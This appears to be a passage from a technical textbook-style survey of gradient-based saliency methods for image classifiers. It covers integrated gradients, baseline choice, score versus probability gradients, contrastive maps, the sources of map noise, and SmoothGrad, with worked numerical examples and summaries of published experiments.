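Their remedy, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a chosen reference input and passes these differences backward in place of derivatives. They tested an early version on a network that distinguished DNA sequences containing both of two patterns from sequences containing only one. In the sequence they plotted, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while gradient times input missed one. This is a single example from the method's inventors, but saturation would be expected to cause this kind of failure.

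### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient and computed it at many points instead of one. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, and fades it in a straight line into the actual image $x$. The attribution of input $i$ is its total change multiplied by its average derivative along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

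For the saturated network with baseline (0, 0), the path to (1, 1) consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Both derivatives are 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, where the score saturates, and 0 after that. Each derivative averages 0.5 along the path, so each input gets 0.5.

The two values sum to 1, which is exactly the change in $y$ between the baseline and the image. This holds in general and is called completeness:

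$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = S(x) - S(x')$$

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets a reader treat each attribution as a share of the change in the output. Plain gradient values can't be read this way because they don't add up to the score or to a change in it. Completeness also provides a way to check the approximation when a program replaces the integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. If the error is larger, the sum needs more steps.

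The four-pixel network shows how much the methods can differ. When the fourth pixel is 2, the image is (1, 2, 0, 2), both units are on, and the score is 9.

| Quantity | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | – |
| Gradient times input | −1 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Drop in score if only this pixel becomes 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

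Gradient times input assigns 12 to the fourth pixel, more than the whole score, because it treats the slope of 6 as constant all the way down to black. The second unit is off for the first two-thirds of the path from the black image, so the pixel's average derivative along the path is only 2, and integrated gradients assigns it 4. Changing only that pixel to black lowers the score by 3.

Integrated gradients gives the first pixel a positive attribution, even though blackening that pixel alone would raise the score from 9 to 10. The attribution is positive because all the pixels brighten together along the path, and for most of the way brightening the first one raises the score. A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that removing the pixel would lower the score.

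The two methods also gave mixed results on Katakam's small images. When a four-pixel shape appeared at random positions and orientations, the brightest pixel of the map fell on the shape in 97% of cases for integrated gradients and 77% for the plain gradient. In another task, where the shape was multiplied into a random background, the figures were 10% and 30%, and the integrated-gradients maps overlapped the shape slightly less well than random maps did. Averaging derivatives along a path helps if they are informative, but in the second task they mostly reflected the background.

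### What the baseline costs

Integrated gradients requires a choice of baseline, and that choice changes the result. With the same network and the original image (1, 2, 0, 1), a black baseline gives (2, 4, 0, 0), while a uniform grey baseline of (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (0, 2, 2, 0). The first pixel loses its credit and the third gains some because each pixel's attribution is multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$. A pixel that matches the baseline therefore gets no credit, however much the score depends on it. With a black baseline, for example, the pixels of a black cat can get almost no credit.

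Sundararajan and colleagues prefer a black baseline for object recognition because a black image contains no objects and has a score near zero. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, object that such an image is also unlike anything the network saw in training, so the method explains the prediction by comparing it with a point where the network's behaviour may be meaningless. Random noise can also serve as a low-scoring baseline, but it has the same problem. Goh and colleagues suspect that no single baseline suits every image while staying close to real data. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) also treats the choice of baseline as more than a minor implementation detail.

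The mathematical case for integrated gradients doesn't remove this dependence. Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from axioms, properties they thought every attribution method should have. One axiom is that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output differs too, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient violates this whenever the score saturates. Another is that two networks computing the same function must get the same attributions, which the plain gradient satisfies but DeepLIFT doesn't. They then showed that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight path always treats interchangeable features equally.

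*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several other sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients, but that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path beforehand. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where they call a preference between two results somewhat subjective. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns everything to the first input, because it is smaller all along the path. Changing the inputs one at a time and averaging over the two possible orders gives each input half.

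The result measures contribution whatever the baseline, so it can't replace the gradient for showing how the score would respond to a slight change in the photograph. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to decide first what to measure differences against. In the four-pixel image with a score of 6, both the gradient and integrated gradients with a black baseline give the fourth pixel zero. Finding out what a brighter fourth pixel would do requires brightening it and running the network again.

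### The same gradient as a recipe for an attack

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that a person doesn't notice, but in a way that makes the classifier err. Ancona and colleagues name the search for such alterations as a practical use of sensitivities. The reason is again the Taylor expansion. A small change $d$ to the image changes the score by about

$$g \cdot d = \sum_i g_i d_i$$

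Suppose an attacker wants to lower the score and can change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$. To first order, the best attack lowers each value with a positive derivative by $\varepsilon$ and raises each value with a negative derivative by $\varepsilon$, which reduces the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. If the limit is instead on the sum of the squared changes, the best direction is $-g$, so for a greyscale image the gradient map shows how much the attack alters each pixel. To make the classifier choose a particular wrong class, the attacker can do the same with the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.

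The effect can be large because an image has so many values. For a 224 by 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and derivatives averaging 0.01 in magnitude, changing each of the 150,528 values by 1/255 (one brightness level in an ordinary image file) moves the score by about 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9, if the linear approximation holds over that distance. A pixel value with a derivative a hundred times the average would contribute only about 0.004 to that total. So the score may be very sensitive to a faint pattern spread over the whole image, even when the map highlights a few pixels and leaves most of the image dark. Scaling the map to a fixed brightness range also hides the total $\sum_i |g_i|$, on which the strength of the attack depends.

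A gradient map can therefore be entirely faithful to the score's local behaviour and still highlight nothing that a person would call evidence. *SmoothGrad* suggests, as one possible explanation for the scattered bright pixels in plain gradient maps, that those pixels may really be central to the network's decision. Nielsen and colleagues go further and call explainability and vulnerability to attack intrinsically linked. They suggest only tentatively that both may stem from highly non-linear networks with more parameters than they need.

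The same caution applies to maps that look right. If the bright pixels lie on a dog's ear, small changes there would move the score for "dog". But the changes that move it most might darken one pixel and brighten its neighbour in a pattern that leaves the ear looking the same to a person. The map drops the signs of the gradient, so this pattern isn't visible in it. Ancona and colleagues warn that people tend to favour attribution methods whose pictures match their expectations, and most people expect to see the ear highlighted. Testing whether the network uses the ear as a person would requires changing the ear visibly, for instance by covering it or replacing it with a cat's, and checking how the score changes.

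## Differentiating the score, the probability or the loss

The backward pass can start from any number the network computes, and the saliency map depends on which one. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "husky" and "malamute", and brightening a patch of fur raises the husky score at a rate of 1 and the malamute score at a rate of 3. The husky probability then falls even though the husky score rises, because the malamute score rises faster. A map of the score can therefore differ greatly from a map of the probability.

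### From score gradients to probability gradients

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log P_c = S_c - \log \sum_k \exp S_k$$

Differentiating the last term produces each score gradient multiplied by $\exp S_k / \sum_j \exp S_j$, which is $P_k$. The gradient of the log-probability is therefore

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the class score minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the class scores. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that a pixel that raises every score at the same rate therefore gets a value of zero, even if that rate is high.

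The gradient of the probability is $P_c \nabla \log P_c$. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log P_c$ for an image labelled $c$, so its gradient is $-\nabla \log P_c$. The gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the loss therefore differ only by a constant factor or a sign. Taking absolute values and rescaling removes both differences, so all three give the same map. The choice is then between this map and the one from the score. If the program computes the loss from the true label but the network predicted a different class, the map explains the true class, not the prediction.

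Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores for their class visualisations because a search for an image that raises a class's probability can also work by lowering the other classes' scores. They gave no separate reason for using scores in saliency maps, and their argument applies only partly there because saliency maps involve no search. A pixel can still be bright in a probability map because it affects a rival class's score. This is useful to someone who wants to know why the classifier chose "husky", but a drawback if they want to know about the husky score alone.

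A more practical reason for using scores is that probability gradients shrink when the network is confident. Separating class $c$ from the average shows why:

$$\nabla \log P_c = (1 - P_c)\nabla S_c - \sum_{k \neq c} P_k \nabla S_k$$

As $P_c$ approaches 1, both terms approach zero. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying from several kinds of data when some are missing, differentiates the score to avoid this. Rescaling the map would undo a uniform shrinkage, but not rounding errors. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) describes a photograph that a ResNet-18 classified as an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when computed from the score but not when computed from the probability. In single-precision arithmetic, such a probability rounds to exactly 1, so the term containing the axolotl's score gradient becomes zero.

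A program can avoid the problem by differentiating the log-odds:

$$\log \frac{P_c}{1 - P_c} = S_c - \log \sum_{k \neq c} \exp S_k$$

The gradient of the log-odds, $\log \frac{P_c}{1 - P_c}$, equals the log-probability gradient divided by $1 - P_c$, so the two saliency maps differ only in scale. A program can compute the log-odds gradient directly from the scores, without forming a probability that rounds to 1.

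### The same predictions with a different map

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised a more basic objection to score gradients. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every class score:

$$\tilde{S}_k(x) = S_k(x) + g(x)$$

Adding the same differentiable function $g(x)$ to every class score multiplies the softmax numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp g(x)$, which cancels. The probabilities, predictions and losses stay the same for every image, but the gradient of each score changes by $\nabla g(x)$, whatever $g$ is.

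In the four-pixel network, the class score is $S_1 = 2h_1 + 3h_2$, which is 6 for the image (1, 2, 0, 1) and has the gradient (2, 2, −2, 0). If a second class has the score $S_2 = h_1$, which is 3 for the same image and has the gradient (1, 1, −1, 0), the first class has a probability of about 0.953. An ordinary ReLU network can add $5x_4$ to both scores with one extra hidden unit that copies the fourth pixel and feeds both classes with weight 5.

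| Output differentiated | Gradient before | Gradient after adding $5x_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score $S_1$ | (2, 2, −2, 0) | (2, 2, −2, 5) |
| Score $S_2$ | (1, 1, −1, 0) | (1, 1, −1, 5) |
| Difference $S_1 - S_2$ | (1, 1, −1, 0) | (1, 1, −1, 0) |
| Log-probability of class 1 | 0.047 × (1, 1, −1, 0) | unchanged |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.045 × (1, 1, −1, 0) | unchanged |
| Loss, if the label is class 1 | −0.047 × (1, 1, −1, 0) | unchanged |

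The fourth pixel goes from black to the brightest pixel in both score maps, although the two networks agree on every image. In the score difference, $5x_4$ cancels. In the log-probability gradient, $\nabla g$ appears once in $\nabla S_c$ and, because the weights sum to one, once in the weighted average subtracted from it, so it cancels there too. It therefore also cancels in the gradients of the probability and the loss.

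The new score maps describe the scores correctly, since brightening the fourth pixel by 0.1 now raises both scores by an extra 0.5. But this shared increase is irrelevant to the decision. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that an individual score gradient is meaningless on its own, which is fair in the sense that the predictions alone don't determine it. The maps of a particular trained network aren't necessarily arbitrary, though, since nobody chose its $g$ to mislead. Lerma and Lucas suggest that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities near an image but very different score gradients, but they don't measure how often this happens.

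Other score-based maps can also change while the probabilities stay the same. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) shows that raising one feature map's weights by the same amount for all classes can brighten or dim a class activation map without changing any probability. Cai proposes differentiating the sum of the score and the log-probability, which keeps the map from vanishing for confident predictions. But because the sum includes the score, a shift shared by all classes still affects the map. In the example, adding $5x_4$ to every score would change the fourth pixel's derivative from 0 to 5.

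This argument doesn't apply to loss gradients, but a network's behaviour doesn't fully determine them either. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a tiny, rapid ripple, $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but a derivative can change by as much as 10. More generally, someone with access to a model can alter it to change its maps while keeping its accuracy about the same.

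### Scores as a model of what images look like

If score gradients could be almost anything, it is puzzling that the maps of ordinary networks so often resemble the object. Srinivas and Fleuret's proposed answer starts from a different reading of the scores. Suppose the network defines a probability density over pairs of an image and a class:

$$p(x, y = c) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is a constant that makes the total equal one. Applying Bayes' rule to find the probability of each class for a given image returns exactly the softmax formula, so this reading is consistent with everything the classifier outputs. The scores are then unnormalised log-densities, meaning log-densities up to a constant. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the image,

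$$\nabla \log p(x \mid y = c) = \nabla S_c(x)$$

The left side is the direction that would make the image more typical of class $c$ under this implicit model. A score map for "goose" would then show which pixels most affect how typical the picture is of geese, whether or not they help to tell geese from swans. Increasing the score, as in a class visualisation, moves the image towards a peak of the density, where it would be especially typical of the class.

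This reading also explains what the arbitrary function $g$ does. Adding it changes how likely the implicit model considers each image overall, but not how likely each class is once the image is given. The weighted average in the log-probability gradient is the gradient of $\log p(x)$, the log-density of the image regardless of class, so

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla \log p(x \mid y = c) - \nabla \log p(x)$$

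*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) uses this relation in the other direction, to estimate what a classifier's gradient should look like. It takes both terms on the right from diffusion models, which learn to generate images, and subtracts one from the other.

Classifier training only rewards correct probabilities, so it doesn't explicitly force the implicit density to match real images. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that the density matches them to some extent anyway, and that this match gives the maps their structure.

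### Testing the density account

To test the hypothesis, they trained networks whose implicit densities should fit real images better or worse than usual. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and a ResNet-18, which reached 78.01% accuracy with ordinary training.

For a better fit they used score-matching, a technique for fitting a density through its derivatives alone. ("Score" here is the statistical term for the gradient of a log-density, not a class score.) Apart from a term that stabilises training, it adds this penalty to the loss, averaged over the training images:

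$$\operatorname{tr} \nabla^2 S_c(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla S_c(x)\|^2$$

The first term is the sum of the score's second derivatives, which is negative near a peak. The second is small where the score is nearly flat. Minimizing both trains the network to place each training image near a peak of its class's density. Computing the first term exactly takes a lot of computation, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated it by adding slight random noise to the image and measuring the average change in the score. In effect, this penalizes the network if noisy copies score higher than the original.

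They also trained one network with the first term reversed, to worsen the fit, and another with only a penalty on the size of the gradient. As one check on the densities, they generated images by adjusting random inputs to increase each network's class scores, then measured how often a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
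|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Reversed score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-size penalty only | 76.60% | 80.07% |

None of the generated images looked realistic, but the measurements changed in the intended directions. The gradient maps followed the same pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's mean value and measured how well the network kept its accuracy. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks did best, and the one with reversed score-matching did worst. Networks that tolerate altered images would do well on this test whatever their maps, so they repeated it with all four sets of maps applied to the same ordinary network. The maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were better than its own at identifying the pixels it could do without, and they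 looked more like the objects.

This is good evidence that changing the implicit density in training changes the maps, but weaker evidence that density is the reason ordinary maps have structure. The gradient-size penalty isn't a method for fitting densities, yet it did better than score-matching on the generated images, so a smoother score function could account for much of the improvement in both cases. The ordinary network also gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, which is hard to reconcile with a close fit. Srinivas and Fleuret don't settle why ordinary training would produce any fit, but suggest that the usual optimiser may itself favour small gradients. The gain also came with a drop in accuracy of 5.8 percentage points with the settings in the table, although they found better-performing settings in a wider search.

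The second pixel test gives the most awkward result for anyone who uses these maps to debug a model. If another network's map predicts a model's behaviour better than the model's own map does, that map may mainly show where the object is, which both networks depend on. A less troubling explanation is that the two networks use similar pixels and the smoother one has a less noisy gradient. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients for interpretation. Failing that, they recommend using them only with networks trained in one of the two better ways. In a later study, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), the gradients of moderately robust networks resembled those of the data density, but the gradients of weakly or excessively robust networks did not.

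### Why this class rather than that one?

The shift argument does not affect differences between scores, and many questions are about such differences. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) phrases them as "Why P, rather than Q?" The simplest way to answer with a gradient map is to differentiate $S_P - S_Q$, which takes one backward pass that starts with 1 at $S_P$, −1 at $S_Q$ and 0 at the other scores. Classifiers with only two classes often have a single output, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability. The output before the sigmoid is already a log-odds, so its ordinary gradient map is contrastive.

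Contrast matters most when an image contains evidence for several classes. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) uses a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a class score backward through the layers by its own rules, highlighted both animals in almost the same way for either class. The contrastive version highlighted only the zebra for "zebra". Cai found a similar effect with Grad-CAM on a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog. The map for the "tiger cat" score also highlighted the dog, while the map for the probability didn't.

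Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compared three choices of what to subtract when there are many classes. Subtracting the plain average of the other classes' maps changed little in a model with 200 classes, because the few serious rivals had little weight in the average. Subtracting only the strongest rival's map ignored the third candidate and made the maps for the top two classes exact negatives of each other. Since a gradient map drops the sign, "why husky rather than malamute?" and "why malamute rather than husky?" would produce the same picture. Their own proposal weights each rival's map by its softmax probability among the rivals. For gradients, this is the log-odds gradient from above, and they prove that it matches the probability gradient up to a factor.

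They tested the options for plain gradients on nine networks by changing ImageNet images slightly in the direction of each gradient's signs. Following the score gradient raised the score most, but following their weighted gradient raised the probability and the accuracy most. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) obtained similar results in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. The test confirms that a higher score needn't mean a better prediction, but it can't show which map explains better, because each gradient naturally does best at raising the quantity it was computed from.

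A test on photographs of 200 bird species is more informative. Wang and Wang applied Grad-CAM to images for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept the regions marked as positive for that second species, blurred the rest, and measured its probability relative to that of the top species. The average rose from 0.290 to 0.406 with score-based maps and to 0.776 with probability-based ones. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test and got 0.461 and 0.759 from a starting value of 0.288, though they could not reproduce the look of the published heatmaps. For pixel-level gradients, Wang and Wang found that the two kinds of map looked almost identical, so a reader probably can't tell from the picture whether a program used the score or the probability.

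Tests of which output to differentiate give conflicting results when they aren't designed around a particular question. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods localised better with scores, but that their overall results fluctuated between scores and probabilities. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), switching a variant of integrated gradients from probabilities to scores worsened a faithfulness measure in all nine combinations of dataset and network.

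Such disagreement is less surprising if the outputs answer different questions, and Wang and Wang recommend choosing case by case. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) classify questions by whether they name an alternative and whether they concern a single class or a group. They note that fur texture may explain why a network predicted "husky" rather than "shih-tzu" but be irrelevant to why it predicted a dog rather than a cat. They tested ten methods, using separate measures for each kind of question, but did not test the plain gradient. For gradient maps, each kind of question corresponds to a different output. "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" calls for the difference between the two scores, "why husky and not anything else?" for the log-odds of husky, and "why a dog?" for the log-odds of the summed probabilities of all the dog breeds. The shift changes none of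 these outputs. The raw score is still suitable for finding out what changes the score itself.

The choice is often an unstated software default. Wang and Wang point out that classifiers in PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, usually output scores without applying the softmax. A method designed to explain probabilities therefore explains scores unless the user adds the softmax.

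## Why the maps are noisy and what smooths them

In the gradient map of a dog photograph, the brighter pixels usually gather over the dog but rarely form a clean shape. Bright pixels sit next to nearly black ones in patches of fur that look uniform, and isolated specks appear across the lawn and sky. Researchers call this noise, meaning variation from pixel to pixel that nothing visible in the photograph explains. The computation is not random, so a second run on the same image gives the same map.

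Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complained in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that many smoothing methods rested on explanations of the noise that nobody had tested rigorously. Several of these explanations now have some evidence behind them, and more than one can be true of the same map.

### Jumps between linear regions

A network made of weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant until a ReLU switches or a maximum moves, and then it can jump. In the four-pixel network, the gradient jumps when the fourth pixel passes 1.5. It is (2, 2, −2, 0) at 1.49 and (−1, 2, 1, 6) at 1.51, while the score rises only from 6 to 6.06. The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with a network's depth, and Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues point out in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) that the number of jumps in the gradient grows with it.

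A small, rapid ripple, like the one Srinivas and Fleuret considered adding to the loss, causes the same problem in a smooth function. Take

$$S(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x), \qquad S'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x)$$

The function is never more than 0.01 from the line $x$, but its derivative swings between 11 and −9, falling from one to the other between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.00314$. Neither value describes how the function behaves over distances large enough to matter. *SmoothGrad* plots a similar effect in a real classifier, where the derivatives for one pixel fluctuate sharply as a photograph changes gradually into a copy that looks the same.

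This shows that the gradient can differ between similar images, but it doesn't explain why neighbouring pixels differ within one map. For convolutional networks the two are related. If the score stays the same when the whole photograph shifts by one pixel, the derivatives shift with it. The difference between the derivatives at two neighbouring pixels then equals how much the shift changes the derivative at one of them. So if the gradient varies erratically between similar images, it will also vary erratically between neighbouring pixels. This is an approximation, because real networks are only roughly insensitive to such shifts.

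### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi and colleagues studied how quickly the gradient changes with the input in simple networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They gave the networks random weights and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative looked like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it showed what they call shattering and looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

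Their explanation counts paths. The derivative is a sum over all the paths from the input to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on. With random weights, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are active for both. Suppose each layer has $N$ units, of which half are on for each input and a quarter for both. Over $L$ layers, each input then has $(N/2)^L$ active paths, and the two share $(N/4)^L$. The correlation is

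$$\frac{(N/4)^L}{(N/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

For 24 layers, this is about one in 17 million. Residual networks such as ResNet-18 have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that paths can bypass layers. Skip connections and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, together slow the correlation's decay to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same contrast in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At 50 layers, the gradients for different images had lost their shared structure in the plain network but kept it in the residual one.

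Goh and colleagues suggest that the scattered pixels in saliency maps may reflect this behaviour, in which case the noise is a true property of the network's gradient. That seems plausible, but the theory doesn't establish it. The analysis covers networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. The analysis also assumes that two inputs share only a quarter of the units in each layer, whereas two nearly identical photographs probably share most of them. Many current classifiers have skip connections, which should make their gradients much less shattered, yet their maps are still noisy.

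### Pooling and strides

Part of the noise has a regular pattern, which suggests that it comes from the network's layout. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) used the Fourier transform to split maps into spatial frequencies. A broad blob consists mostly of low frequencies, and a fine checkerboard of high ones. Averaged over 1,000 images, maps from gradient methods had more power at high frequencies than maps from methods that alter the image and record how the prediction changes.

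They traced much of this to max-pooling, which sends the whole backward signal to one position and zeros to the rest, whereas average-pooling would divide it evenly. In a ResNet50, the high-frequency share of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step on the way back to the pixels. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the pattern doesn't depend on training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly lowered the share. A VGG16, an older network without skip connections, gave similar results.

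A filter's stride, the step by which it moves, can also leave a pattern in the gradient. For example, a one-dimensional filter might be three pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, with all its weights equal to 1 and a gradient of 1 at every output. Every second pixel then lies under two filter positions and the others under one, so the pixel gradient alternates between 1 and 2. In two dimensions, the values are 1, 2 and 4, arranged in a regular grid. The weights of a trained filter could cancel this pattern, but training doesn't guarantee that they will.

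Muzellec and colleagues report consistent results for a vision transformer and for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Neither design normally includes max-pooling, so max-pooling can't be the whole cause, but both move across the image in large steps. The transformer's first layer cuts the image into separate patches, which fits the grid-like artefacts that Wróbel and colleagues attributed to that layer and to attention.

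Their remedy, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient. It adds almost no computation, and they report that it improved every gradient method they tried. They chose the cut-off for each network and method to maximise a faithfulness score, computed by adding and removing pixels, so we should expect some improvement on that kind of score. They also tested whether the filtered gradient could still predict the effect of small changes to the image. Its error was close to the full gradient's and smaller than that of shuffled or random gradients. But a filtered gradient can't predict the effect of finely alternating patterns, which adversarial attacks can use, because the filter removes those patterns from the gradient.

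### Irrelevant features that pass through the layers

Kim and colleagues proposed that saliency maps are noisy because networks don't filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. A pixel can have a nonzero derivative only if at least one active path connects it to the score. If background features activate ReLUs in successive layers, their pixels will appear in the map.

Kim and colleagues tested whether a map can highlight something useless by replacing the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixel values and training a network on the result. The patch carried no information about the class, and accuracy on test images hardly changed. The gradient maps were still nonzero inside the patch, and the researchers concluded that saliency maps can be "untruthful".

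The maps still accurately reflect the network's sensitivity to the patch, which training did not reduce to zero. The experiment disproves the assumption that a bright pixel must carry information about the class. Kim and colleagues caution that some of the noise may have sources other than irrelevant features.

They also outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images and switched off activations inside the network in random order, either on the object or in the background. Switching off object activations reduced the winning class's lead over its closest rival more than switching off background activations did. But judging by eye, they found that the feature maps seemed to retain both kinds about equally often, and they left measuring this to others. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, they traced the backward signal through the layers. In the background, the signal was small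 near the output and grew as it was multiplied by more weights.

Rectified Gradient, or RectGrad, lets the signal through a ReLU only if the unit's activation times the incoming signal exceeds a threshold. Each layer has its own threshold, usually set at the 98th percentile. Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input is the special case with a threshold of zero, apart from a final step that removes negative values. RectGrad's maps have almost no background noise, but like those of guided backpropagation, they are no longer gradients, and some of their clarity comes from the rule itself. The original version also multiplies the result by the pixel values. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) shows that this multiplication systematically neglects dark features even when they are relevant, and recommends dropping it.

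### SmoothGrad

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) sorts the remedies into those that change backpropagation, like RectGrad, and those that add noise in order to remove it. SmoothGrad belongs to the second group. It adds random Gaussian noise to the image, computes the gradient for the noisy copy, repeats this with fresh noise, and averages the results:

$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

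The usual settings are about 50 copies and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, so the method takes about 50 forward and backward passes instead of one. A related method, NoiseGrad, adds the noise to the network's weights rather than the image, and FusionGrad adds it to both.

The wavy function shows what the average does. For Gaussian noise, the exact average of its derivative is

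$$1 + 10\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}\cos(1000x)$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$, the exponential factor is $e^{-50}$, and the average differs from 1 by less than $10^{-20}$. With $\sigma = 0.0005$, the factor is 0.88, so the average still swings between about −7.8 and 9.8. The noise has to span several waves to cancel them. Goh and colleagues similarly argue that in ReLU networks the copies must fall in many different linear regions, because averaging gradients from the same region changes nothing. But too much noise makes the map irrelevant to the photograph.

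Averaging a finite number of copies also leaves some error. In the wavy example with $\sigma = 0.01$, the derivatives have a standard deviation of about 7, so the average over 50 copies is typically off by about 1, which is as large as the quantity being estimated. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies.

The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. Averaging the signed derivatives and then taking absolute values gives 1, but taking absolute values first gives about 6.4, because positive and negative swings can no longer cancel. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes SmoothGrad as averaging normalised saliency maps. If those maps contain absolute values, the average will be smoother than a single map but will still include the size of the fluctuations.

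Noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. A completely black pixel, for example, has a negative brightness in half the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to such copies, reports a proportion as high as 12.62%, and adapts the sampling to avoid them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* recommends keeping the copies within the valid range. Simply clipping the values makes dark parts of the image lighter in the copies, because the noise can then only brighten a black pixel, by $0.4\sigma$ on average.

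### Less noise or a different model?

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* attributes the cleaner maps to the fluctuations cancelling while the main signal remains. The wavy function supports this view. A gradient of 1 describes how $S$ responds to $x$ better than 11 or −9 does, because the waves never change the output by more than 0.01.

There is a second description of the same calculation. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average score:

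$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S_c(x+\epsilon)\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[S_c(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of a different model, one that outputs the original network's average score over noisy copies of the input. For the wavy function, that model is almost exactly $x$. In the four-pixel network with $\sigma = 0.5$, the second hidden unit is on in about 21% of copies, and the smoothed gradient is about (1.38, 2, −1.38, 1.24) instead of (2, 2, −2, 0). The fourth pixel is no longer black in the map, which is useful because raising that pixel from 1 to 2 would increase the score by 3. But the map is wrong about slight changes to that pixel in the actual image, which don't change the score at all.

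*Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls SmoothGrad's attributions slightly less precise locally, which understates how far the noisy copies are from the original image. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.15$, the Euclidean distance between a 224 by 224 colour image and a noisy copy is about 58. Changing every value by one brightness level moves the image by only about 1.5. The copies are visibly grainy, and a network trained on clean photographs may treat them differently from the original.

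SmoothGrad is thus a reasonable choice for finding the broad regions that affect a score, but it is poorly suited to studying adversarial attacks because they exploit the fluctuations it averages away. A simple precaution is to run the classifier on the noisy copies. If it usually predicts another class for them, the smoothed map describes behaviour that the original photograph doesn't trigger.

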